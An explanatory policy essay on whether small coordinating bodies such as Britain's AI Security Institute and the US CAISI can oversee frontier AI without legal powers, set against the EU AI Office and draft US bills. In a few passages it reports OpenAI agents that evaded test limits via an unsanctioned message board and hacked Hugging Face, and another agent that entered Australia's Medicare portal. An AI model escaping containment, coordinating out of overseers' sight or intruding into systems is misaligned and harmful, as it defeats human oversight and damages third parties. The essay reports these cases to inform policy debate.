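# Can small coordinating government units oversee frontier AI risk without line authority?

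## What these units are and what it would mean for them to oversee frontier AI

Several governments monitor frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, through small bodies that cannot give orders to the companies that build it. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models for dangerous abilities, often before their public release. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which does similar work inside the Commerce Department. Since October 2026, it has also had a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force). Other countries have AI ministers, councils or safety institutes. Safety institutes are government bodies that test and study frontier AI, usually without regulatory powers.

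Governments have started to treat this as urgent. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that AI might soon develop with little or no human involvement. He wants an international agreement on this. He also asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help in evaluating their models, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), but he had no legal power to require either. On 18 November, the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that companies working with the government by choice may still keep a new model from testers until after its launch or stay quiet about an incident, and that nothing need happen if AISI thinks a model is unsafe and its developer disagrees.

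In Washington, the same arrangement is closer to a matter of principle. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

### Line authority, and doing without it

Line authority is the legal or hierarchical right to give binding orders to a company or to another part of government. A minister has it over the officials in their department, and a food regulator that can order a recall has it over food companies. A coordinating unit is a small government body that works by informing, persuading and convening others, without line authority over them.

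AISI cannot compel companies or the rest of the British state to act, though people tend to notice only the first limit. Its founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that the institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". If its testers find that a model gives dangerous medical advice, they can tell the health regulators but cannot make them act. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found that many British regulators deal with some AI harm but no single body coordinates them.

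These units mostly have agreements instead of powers. Under a voluntary access agreement, which no court will enforce, a developer lets a government unit test its models. The most important tests are pre-deployment evaluations, which check for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before the developer releases the model to the public.

These units may also have borrowed authority, which is influence that comes from the backing of a president, a prime minister or a department with formal powers. Burnham's warning drew on his conversations with AISI, and in the days before it he had called or met the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind to press them on what their own research was showing. A company's chief executive will probably take that conversation more seriously than an email from a testing team. But the influence belongs to the prime minister, and the unit could lose it as soon as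 his priorities change.

### Four steps of oversight

"Oversight" can mean anything from reading what a company publishes to shutting it down, so it helps to divide it into four steps. First, someone outside the company has to know that the system exists and get enough access, early enough, to examine it. Second, someone has to judge the risk, which takes skilled people, computing power and some idea of how much danger is too much. Third, whoever controls the model or governs its developer has to say what they will do about the finding and why. Fourth, someone has to be able to stop or change what happens, even when the developer wants to continue.

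A coordinating unit need not take all four steps itself. Oversight exists if the unit's findings reliably reach a minister who can block a release and the minister reliably acts on them, even if the unit never orders anything. Other tests make the question trivial. AISI and CAISI already pass if oversight means only examining models, and they fail by definition if the unit itself must pull a model from the market.

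Suppose a developer has trained a new model, its own engineers have been using it for two months, and the public release is four weeks away. The unit has staff and computers but no powers.

The unit has to ask the developer for access to the model, and the developer can refuse. It can also agree but deliver late, or provide a weaker version than the one its engineers use, and it doesn't have to disclose the two months of internal use. Another government can also block access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading American labs to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Access resumed after 17 days, which is more than half the time the testers had in the imagined case.

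Even if the model arrives with two weeks left to test it, the developer can still make it hard to judge, for instance by leaving every safeguard on, so that testers measure those safeguards and learn little about the model's underlying abilities. CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI partly address this. Developers may supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

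Other obstacles at this step do not result from anyone's actions. AISI's founding paper concedes that evaluations may not find the limits of what a model can do, or give assurance that safeguards work. The Commons committee lists ten gaps in Britain's framework, and the first is that it defines neither acceptable harm nor risk thresholds. Without those definitions, the testers might report that the model took a novice through six of the ten stages of a cyberattack, and nobody could say whether six is too many.

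The remits differ as well. AISI's founding paper includes loss of control among its priorities, meaning that people can no longer constrain what a system does. CAISI is to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to its official NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Two competent teams could therefore test the same model and report different risks.

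Now suppose the testers find that a few hours of clever prompting gets past the safeguards, and they report this to the developer. The company may well fix the problem, since no company wants to ship a safeguard that breaks in an afternoon. But it can also reply that the test was unrealistic, or not reply at all. The unit could publish the finding if its agreement permits that, but it would risk not being invited to test again. Its own government can also ignore the finding, and even a department about to buy the model has no obligation to read the report.

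A duty to respond would help here. It would legally require a public answer to a body's recommendations but not compliance with them, which makes it much weaker than a power of command. The committee's list of ten gaps does not include the lack of a duty to respond. The gaps range from access and incident reporting to liability and whistleblowers, and most concern seeing, judging and stopping.

Finally, the developer decides to release on schedule with the flaw in place. AISI's founders had already decided that the institute would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions", so the testers go to a minister. In Britain the minister has no power to halt the release either, which is another of the gaps the committee identified. The minister can only telephone the developer, threaten legislation or argue with it in public. If the developer is publishing the model's weights (the numbers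 that make up the trained system), even a power to stop the release would be of little use a day later, because anyone could already have copied the weights and could run them.

Most real releases never reach this point, because the testers and the company agree, or agree closely enough. A long run of friendly evaluations is therefore good evidence that a unit can examine and judge models when everyone is content for it to do so, but weak evidence about the case the committee had in mind, where the two sides look at the same model and disagree.

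### What a unit has to work with

In *The Tools of Government* (1983), the political scientist Christopher Hood described four basic resources, each of which a government can use both to gather information and to change how people behave. Nodality, as he called it, is a position at the centre of an information network, where a government sees together things that others see only separately. Authority is the legal or official power to command, forbid, permit or certify. Treasure is money, and organisation is skilled people with their buildings and equipment. To learn about a crime, for example, a government can offer a reward (treasure), require witnesses to testify (authority) or send out its own detectives (organisation).

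A coordinating unit has some staff, computing resources and money. The AI Security Institute says on its website that it has more than a hundred technical staff and priority access to public supercomputers. It also spends part of its budget on grants to outside researchers. These grants can fund research, but they are unlikely to persuade a frontier developer to change its plans.

Such a unit ought to be strong in nodality. A developer knows its own models, while the unit may have tested all its rivals' models and can compare them. The founding paper stresses that the institute could act as a "trusted intermediary" between firms, because competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what they can tell each other. The institute could also bring in secret knowledge about weapons and attacks that no company holds. The American center has a similar position. SecureWorld's *Major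 U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reported that the center had completed more than 40 assessments and listed every major US frontier lab as a participant.

A central position also helps a unit to be heard. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. On the day Burnham gave his November warning, he asked the institute to publish the letter in which it had briefed him on the growing risks. This did not oblige any company to act, but it made the institute's view of the danger national news and linked it to the prime minister.

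AISI has much of this nodality only as long as developers cooperate. A tax office is also central to an information network, but the law requires people to send it information. AISI receives information because developers choose to share it, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri say plainly that the institute depends on their goodwill and that only legislation would change this. The four resources are therefore less separate than a list suggests, because a unit without authority also has less secure access to information.

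A coordinating unit lacks authority, though perhaps less completely than it first seems. Hood's category of authority covers certificates and approvals as well as commands. A unit that could not give orders might still issue an official certificate, and if buyers or insurers came to insist on it, developers would have a reason to submit to testing. AISI's founders ruled this out when they wrote that its evaluations would not designate any system as "safe". That was an honest choice, given what they admitted about the limits of testing, but it left the institute with very little besides its information and its people.

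As a rough prediction, a unit without line authority should manage two of the four steps, seeing and judging, fairly well for as long as developers cooperate, because these depend mainly on information and organisation. It should struggle with getting an answer and stopping a release, which depend mainly on authority, unless it can borrow some or bad publicity has the same effect.

### The bodies and their formal powers

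The table gives the formal position only. Informal influence can be much larger.

| Body | Parent body | Legal basis | What it may demand | What it may stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Cabinet Office | Government decision; no statute | Nothing; developers share models by agreement | Nothing |
| CAISI (US) | NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency | Departmental decision and voluntary agreements | Nothing; developers share models by agreement | Nothing |
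| SI Force (US) | White House | Presidential announcement | Nothing in its own right | Nothing in its own right |
| Minister for AI (UK) | Cabinet Office and the business department | Appointment by the prime minister | Work and advice from the minister's own officials | No power to halt a model's release |
| AI Safety Institute (Japan) | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Government decision | Nothing | Nothing |
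| AI Office (EU) | European Commission | The EU's AI Act | Documents, information and access to models | The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the government broke up that department. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of Whitehall. The move brought it closer to the prime minister but gave it no new power over anyone. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, attends Cabinet. Penketh notes in *All change in government departments for the tech sector* that he works across two departments, while a different minister heads the business one.

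CAISI is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though parts of its own page still use the old abbreviation. The change appears to follow from an executive order of 29 September 2026 that told federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The center's parent agency has no regulatory authority to pass down to it, a point the Federation of American Scientists made about the center's predecessor. A statute would not necessarily change that, because a legislature can protect a body's existence in law without giving it power over companies. A draft bill of June 2026 from the House Science Committee (2026) would write the center's duties into law, but developers would still enter into agreements voluntarily.

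Members of a coordinating unit can hold powers that the unit itself lacks, as in the SI Force. Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026) lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission among the SI Force's leaders. That commission can investigate companies and take them to court, but the task force's only job is to coordinate.

The table includes Japan's institute as an example of a wider group. An OECD analyst's entry, *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), describes the British body as the model for later ones in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore. The table includes the EU's AI Office as a contrast because it works under a law that gives the Commission powers at all four steps.

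### Four positions

People who accept every line of that table still disagree about what governments should do. Some defend expert testers who rely on voluntary cooperation. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* argues that a technical body without powers can give companies and the public information they would otherwise lack. Others want a regulator with legal powers, because developers' consent is least dependable when oversight matters most. The Commons committee leans this way, calling for statutory access to models and a power to halt deployment.

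Other proposals rely on ministers, councils and task forces close to the head of government. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) cites Britain's pandemic-era Vaccines Taskforce as proof of what an empowered unit answering to the prime minister can do. An intermediate option, between voluntary testers and a full regulator, is a small body with a few narrow legal rights, such as a right to see models and a right to a public answer. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) comes close to this when it asks Congress to authorise CAISI and give it "interagency levers".

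## The case for expert testers who rely on voluntary cooperation

The investor Ian Hogarth recalled in a progress report for the AI Security Institute (AISI) that when he arrived in Whitehall in June 2023 to set up what became the institute, the department responsible for AI had just one AI researcher. With so little expertise, ministers could hardly write sensible rules for frontier models or check what companies told them. Hogarth and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, set out to hire people who could at least check the companies' claims. Companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", Sunak says in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

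The founders deliberately gave these testers no power to fail anyone. In the founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued that governments must understand AI better before they can regulate it well. On this view, testing should come first, and any rules should be based on what the testers learn.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, makes much the same argument for CAISI, with more recent evidence. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were found to be far better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. Experts had warned of this for over a year, yet the White House had to put together a task force in days, and the agency that defends America's critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos weeks later. IFP blames the government's lack of knowledge. Companies keep what they know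 secret because they compete, and the few briefings officials get are "high-level and sanitized". Officials who know so little can ignore a real danger or just as easily overreact to an imaginary one. A team of experts would help with both mistakes, even without any powers of its own, provided that people with powers listened to it.

Vice President JD Vance reaches a similar conclusion, but because he doubts regulation itself. In IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026), he called the companies' requests for rules "a bit of a Trojan horse", without explaining what he thinks they hope to gain. Two weeks later, according to IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026), he said that competition and existing product liability law could do much of what regulation is meant to do, and that government should add to them only if they failed.

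Two groups defend voluntary testing for different reasons. Hogarth and IFP want the state to know more about AI but leave open what it should do with that knowledge. Vance mainly wants to avoid a large new set of rules. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, is closer to Hogarth and IFP. He told Paul Sandle of Reuters in August 2026 that Britain would look at regulation if voluntary testing no longer protected the public.

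### What the companies have agreed to

Britain's access began as a promise with few details. In June 2023 Sunak announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give the government "early or priority access" to their models. Two months later Hogarth would not tell the reporter for TIME's *Ian Hogarth* what kind of access, if any, Britain had secured. By August 2026, according to Narayan, AISI saw almost every frontier model from Western companies before release, and only the United States had the same access.

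In the US, CAISI's predecessor signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, these let it receive major new models before and after public release and do research with the companies. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also renegotiated the two older deals to fit the Trump administration's priorities, and a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* confirmed that both partnerships continue under updated memoranda.

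Under the agreements described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can test models before and after release. Specialists from other agencies can take part, partly through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes, and the tests can take place in classified facilities. CAISI has also tested some leading models that their developers had not released, which an inspector of products on the market would not see. NIST presents the looseness of the agreements as an advantage, since CAISI can adapt its work as the models change without waiting for Congress.

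The same looseness means the companies have promised less than it may seem. NIST announced no minimum testing period and described any product improvements as voluntary.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 gives the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer passes it to other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days and that some people in the industry wanted 14. The National Security Agency runs the classified benchmarks, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Participation is still voluntary. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to require licences or prior clearance.

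By September the administration had not published the framework it built under this order. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked for its release, arguing that Congress needs to see it before writing its own rules. The secrecy also weakens the case for voluntary testing, because outsiders who have never seen the terms cannot tell whether companies are keeping to them.

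### How a test runs

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* is the fullest account of the process and describes the method the institute's staff worked out in their first year.

The testers do most of their work before they get access to the model. They design their experiments, have colleagues review them and even draft the report, leaving room for the results. This saves time during the limited testing period. It also makes it harder for anyone to play down a worrying result after seeing the scores.

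The developer then gives them access. AISI's staff want the version the public will get and a "helpful only" version, which does not refuse dangerous requests. Without the second version, they might learn that a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, but not whether it could. The testers also want to switch safeguards on and off, train the model further on particular tasks, and regularly discuss findings with the company's own evaluators.

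Testing starts with automated questions and tasks, which take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including the time staff need to check and write up the results. If something looks alarming, testers spend another week or two probing the model by hand for abilities the automated tests missed. In the most serious cases, outside experts attack the model at length, or the institute compares how well people do a task with the model and with ordinary tools such as web search. Either takes several more weeks. At this pace, the 30 days in the American order would cover the first two rounds and perhaps the start of the third, while the industry's 14 days would leave little time for anything after the first.

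AISI and the developers both have secrets to protect. AISI gives each developer and each exercise a code name and limits who can see what. It also wants guarantees that developers will not log the tests, since a developer that saw them could train its model to pass.

The testers then report privately to the developer, ideally before release. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks safeguards, told The New York Times that companies try to fix the problem and then "report something back to us". The institute may later publish a summary, as it did for Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. But it keeps its methods confidential and publishes only some of its results, leaving out trade secrets and anything that might help an attacker. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as AISI was then called, described itself as "a secondary check" and gave no warranty that its feedback was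 accurate.

### Why a tester without powers might learn more

A law can force a company to hand over a model, but it is much harder to force the company's best engineers to explain how to get the most out of it, or to mention an odd result they don't yet understand. Much of what AISI's testers ask for is this kind of help. They are more likely to get it if candour doesn't hurt the company, because engineers who thought the testers might fine their employer would probably call a lawyer and answer only the questions put to them.

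Companies also benefit from cooperating. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark welcomed the 2024 agreement because it gave the company expert testing before wide release. MeriTalk reported that the American and British institutes planned to advise both Anthropic and OpenAI on safety improvements. A developer that wants its safeguards to work has good reason to let a skilled team try to break them for free.

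It is harder to say how much of this candour depends on the testers having no powers. The EU's AI Office could eventually offer a comparison, since it deals with many of the same companies and can demand information, but its enforcement powers are only a few months old. The openness is also limited. According to The New York Times, AISI's researchers do not learn how companies train their best models, which may be what a tester most needs to know to predict the next one. And companies might cooperate partly because they fear regulation. If so, Narayan's remark that he would consider regulating them accounts for some of the cooperation that defenders of the voluntary system credit to trust, and companies might cooperate less with testers from a government that ruled out regulation for good.

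### The danger of writing rules too early

The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* contrasts Britain's approach with "rigid, one-size-fits-all rules". Such rules are a serious worry because models can improve faster than legislators expect. AISI measured how well language models answered 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. If a legislature had set a legal limit of 50% on such a test in 2021, the limit would have seemed distant, but the best models would have exceeded it within two years, whether or not they had become dangerous in practice. Companies would then have had to comply with the limit or lobby to change it.

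AISI's staff think the science is "too nascent" to certify that a model is safe. They also admit they choose which models to test partly by the computing power used in training, and that this could miss dangerous ones. A research team can drop a poor measure within a week, while a regulator may have to consult, publish a new rule and defend it in court.

This is a good argument against putting fixed thresholds into a statute. It is a much weaker argument against a legal right to examine models, because an examiner doesn't need to know in advance how much danger is too much. It also doesn't rule out a law that lets an agency set the thresholds and revise them.

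Waiting also has risks, and IFP's account of the scramble over Mythos describes a government that learned too late. Vance would add more rules if the present approach fails, which assumes that someone will notice the failure in time. On 29 September 2026, the heads of six AI companies signed an accord with Donald Trump on internal controls and outside audits. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the text accepts that it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law. The signatories also left open what would show that it was time to do so.

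### People and secrets

Hogarth's team grew from that single researcher to more than 30 technical researchers in about a year. Outside the senior leadership, AISI pays at most £145,000, and many of its staff gave up packages worth millions at AI companies for what some call a "tour of duty". Interesting research probably attracts such people more than enforcement would. Hogarth also needed mainly a budget and the prime minister's support, while a new regulator would need a statute before it could open, and then lawyers, formal procedures and a way to hear appeals.

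That explains why a government might start with a research body, and perhaps why it should keep one. But AISI hired quickly because it had interesting work and political backing, and it would keep both if Parliament gave powers to another organisation.

The argument from secret knowledge is the most solid of the four. According to the founding paper, only governments can run national security tests, because the tests depend on very sensitive information. To judge whether a model's instructions for a weapon would work, a tester has to know what does work, and governments classify some of that. The accord's outside auditors could check a company's controls but would not normally have this knowledge. AISI can draw on the National Cyber Security Centre and Britain's defence scientists, and CAISI has its taskforce. This shows that the tester should belong to the state, but not that it should rely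 on voluntary cooperation, since a regulator with security clearances could use the same secrets.

### Does the tester need to be powerless, or only separate?

There are good reasons to keep testing separate from enforcement even if companies would be candid with an enforcer. Early findings are often tentative. Engineers can still use them, but a company threatened with a ban would contest them line by line, and testers might then report only what they could prove. Testers who also approved models would have a motive to overlook later evidence that they had been wrong.

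Both reasons suggest that a different body should hold the powers, as does the institute's own account of its purpose. According to its founding paper, the institute's research would supply tools for regulation. The AI Security Institute later wrote that its evaluations help governments decide "if, when and how to intervene", but that help is worth much less if nobody can intervene. Britain has built the testing body but has so far not given another body the power to intervene.

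The best reply comes from the argument about candour. If AISI passed everything it learned to a regulator, developers would treat its testers as working for that regulator, even if the two bodies were formally separate. AISI would have to withhold some of what it learned to keep developers' trust, but if it withheld everything, the regulator would know no more than ministers did in 2023.

A government could compromise by having the tester pass on a finding only when the danger is severe and the developer has refused to deal with it. Or it could give the regulator its own right to examine models, so that the regulator never has to rely on what engineers tell the testers in confidence. Either arrangement would probably make companies more guarded, though nobody knows by how much.

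Developers already accept some risk that what testers find will reach regulators. Companies signed up even though AISI's founding paper provided for sharing findings with policymakers and regulators where appropriate, and CAISI brings evaluators from other agencies into its tests. In Britain that may be because regulators who hear about a dangerous model still cannot block its release. But it does suggest that developers can be candid with testers even when regulators may learn the results, so anyone who defends the present system and wants no regulator at all needs a further argument. Vance's is that heavy regulation could make the problem worse, but that argument doesn't depend on AISI's and CAISI's testing.

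## The case for a regulator with legal powers

In its November report, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee calls AISI's work invaluable and urges the government to protect the company cooperation and access to talent it depends on. But the committee criticises Britain for building so little else. AISI can examine a model and give advice, but the developer decides how much risk the public will run. The committee thinks that decision should be made by the government, which is accountable to Parliament.

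One argument for legal powers is that an AI model can harm people who never bought anything from the company that built it. If a new model makes it much easier to attack hospital computers, patients suffer. The company's executives may be careful, but they also have competitors and investors to think about, and voters cannot remove them.

Legal powers also affect which models the testers get to see. A developer that can refuse testing will be most tempted to do so when a launch is late or its own engineers have found something embarrassing. Voluntary testing could therefore work well for years and then fail on the model that most needed it. A coalition letter to the US Senate from ARI (2026), whose signatories range from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, makes this point about the labs' promises of transparency, which it says reach "only as far as tech companies will allow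 them to".

Under either argument, AISI itself would not need legal powers if a separate regulator could get access to any model and act on what the testers found.

### The committee's ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's inquiry opened on 13 October with former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, who said they had left over safety concerns. MPs then put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The chair, Liam Byrne, said afterwards that "we cannot allow AI companies freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control".

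Some of the ten gaps the committee then listed concern what happens long before a release. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents got around the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, described the incident in a letter to the AI minister, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked what reporting requirements applied and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. A tester who gets a model a few weeks before its launch would have been too late to prevent this, because the agents did the damage during the company's own testing. The committee therefore wants controls on training and internal use, and enforceable containment rules.

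It also calls for mandatory incident reporting. This would help with incidents that a company knows about and would rather keep quiet, but not with those that nobody has noticed. Another OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare portal, and the intrusion took months to detect and disclose, according to Carla Baker of the security firm Palo Alto Networks. In *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026), Baker argues that a reporting duty will have little effect unless companies also monitor their agents while they are running.

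Two more of the gaps are the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims and of any requirement for safety evidence before release. Filling them would shift the burden of proof to developers. At present AISI has to find a danger, and if it runs out of time, the developer can release the model. If the law required evidence of safety, an inconclusive test would count against release.

That is a big change and a difficult one because, as AISI's own staff have pointed out, the science is too immature to certify that a model is safe. A regulator that demanded proof of safety would have to block every model or accept paperwork that proved very little. The rule would probably have to require less, such as evidence that the developer had looked for certain dangers and that its safeguards had withstood a determined attack.

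The committee separates the power to stop a deployment from safeguards for irreversible release. A regulator can still act after launch if the model runs on the developer's own computers, but it must act before a developer publishes the weights.

Closing the last two gaps, liability and whistleblower protection, would require hardly any inspectors. Courts can make a company pay for harm, and employees often know about a problem months before any official could. The witnesses who opened the committee's inquiry were former employees.

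MPs did not expect a regulator to manage all this alone. They proposed five approaches that would work together: rules aimed at known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the people affected, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm partly answers the worry that legislators will write thresholds that soon go out of date. Since 1974, British workplace safety law has required employers to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable", and what counts as practicable has changed as machinery has changed. A similar duty on AI developers would not need a test score in the statute. But it would be vaguer than a fixed threshold, and companies might not know what it required of them until a regulator or a court told them.

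### Regulating the developer or the user

The British government used to favour a different approach. When asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, a minister replied that existing expert regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Under this approach, the medical regulator checks an AI tool that reads scans, and the financial regulator checks one that approves loans. This makes sense for many products, since people who understand hospitals are better placed to judge a hospital's software than people who understand neural networks.

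Regulation at the point of use works less well when the fault lies in the underlying model. A hospital can stop using a model that gives bad advice, but it cannot retrain the model. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which often have less money and are less able to spot the problem. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* that the committee wants a new oversight body with enforcement powers covering the whole AI supply chain. The agents that hacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so no regulator at the point of use would have been responsible for them.

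The existing regulators were also short of money. In 2024 the Commons science committee called the £10 million the government had given them for AI "clearly insufficient", according to Tech Monitor. Professional Security's *MPs on AI* reports that the same MPs doubted whether regulators had the capacity for the job, even though one regulator, Ofcom, had just received broad new powers under the Online Safety Act. Any new AI regulator would also need enough staff time to use its powers, or they would achieve little.

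### The clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

By October 2026, Narayan (2026) had told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the government could not leave it to AI companies alone to judge and control the dangers of their own products. He promised to consider how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, could better protect essential services. In a speech the same day, he said that amendments would cover loss of control, the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, and proper reviews afterwards.

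The government tabled an amendment on 19 October, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a new clause that would go well beyond incident reports, giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their models and require developers to run their own tests. Ministers could sanction companies that did not comply.

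The clause reaches developers through their customers. Suppose an electricity company uses an American model to plan its repairs. Because the bill covers essential services, it could also cover both the model and its developer as a "critical supplier", wherever the developer is based. The same could happen if the company had built its own tool on an open-weight model.

This would give Britain its first legal right to see some models. How far the right extends is less clear. A developer comes within scope because an essential service already uses one of its products, but the models that most worry the Commons committee are often unreleased, so essential services such as electricity companies aren't using them. Smith also mentions sanctions but no power to halt a release, and the committee still listed that power as missing a month later. Much will depend on secondary legislation, which the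 government plans to write after consulting industry. Baker makes the same point about incident reporting, which depends on which organisations are covered and what counts as "frontier" or as an "incident".

Smith's main complaint is the lack of scrutiny. The government introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, which left a single Monday as probably the only real chance for either House to examine it. The criticism is fair, and it is awkward for supporters of regulation because the committee's best argument for legal powers is that decisions about risk should be accountable to Parliament, which has barely discussed this broad power.

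### Developers beyond reach

Smith also argues that Britain depends too heavily on AI companies to risk annoying them. No British company develops general-purpose AI, and the Commons committee concedes that firms based in the United States and China build most of the advanced models. A developer that dislikes British rules can delay its model's release in Britain or withhold it. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States.

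Delays can do harm. In October someone used OpenAI's tools to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts think about 70% of websites use. British defenders who get the best models a month late may be looking for such flaws after foreign attackers have found them. But the figures are weaker evidence against regulation than they look. Britain had no law on frontier AI and still had delays on 7% of releases, so many delays must have other causes. The EU's rate was four percentage points higher, and that difference is a better guide to the effect of its AI Act, though other European laws may account for some of it.

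A harder problem is that national powers stop at the border. Members of the House of Lords called in September for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. One response, reported in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026), was that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology. A British minister could order a developer to stop serving a model to British customers, but the model would keep running elsewhere, and a cyberattack can come from anywhere. A British right of access would also have been of little use in September, when the White House asked American labs to withhold their models. With open-weight models from China, there may be nobody to give an order to. The committee proposes a global convention on AI safety, which it wants Britain to pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. A convention could help a great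 deal, but a regulator cannot count on countries agreeing to one.

### What the EU can already do

The EU deals with foreign developers by regulating access to its market. Its AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, and companies based outside the EU must appoint a representative there. These duties took effect in August 2025. The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

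The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will, which can be well before release. The AI Office should therefore not have to rely on a company's goodwill to learn that a very large model exists. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

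Suppose the Office suspects that a company has underestimated how much its model helps with cyberattacks. The Office can demand the company's documents and any further information it needs to check compliance. If that is not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model, including its source code. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can tell the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

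A company that refuses access, supplies misleading information or ignores such a measure risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. A chief executive would notice a fine of that size, but a company might still decide to pay it if it was convinced that it was about to win the race for the most valuable technology in history.

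The Act also has gaps. It largely excludes research and testing done before a model reaches the market, so it might have helped little in the Hugging Face case. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

The powers have been in force for only four months, which is too short for a contested case. The Commission would have to request documents, evaluate the model and hear the company's side, and the company could then go to the EU's Court of Justice. Even if the powers work for the EU, similar powers might not work for Britain, because companies will put up with more to sell to about 450 million Europeans than to about 70 million Britons.

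### Three bills in Congress

Foreign developers would be much less of a problem for a US regulator, since most of the leading Western labs are American. It could send inspectors to the building where a model is being trained. The American bills are therefore important even if they are unlikely to pass.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious AI bills under consideration in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system of evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models.

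| Bill | Sponsors | Who tests | How the government could block a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block one that seems unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | A model needs approval before release |
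| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | The government can block a dangerous model, but the bill sets no binding federal safety standards |

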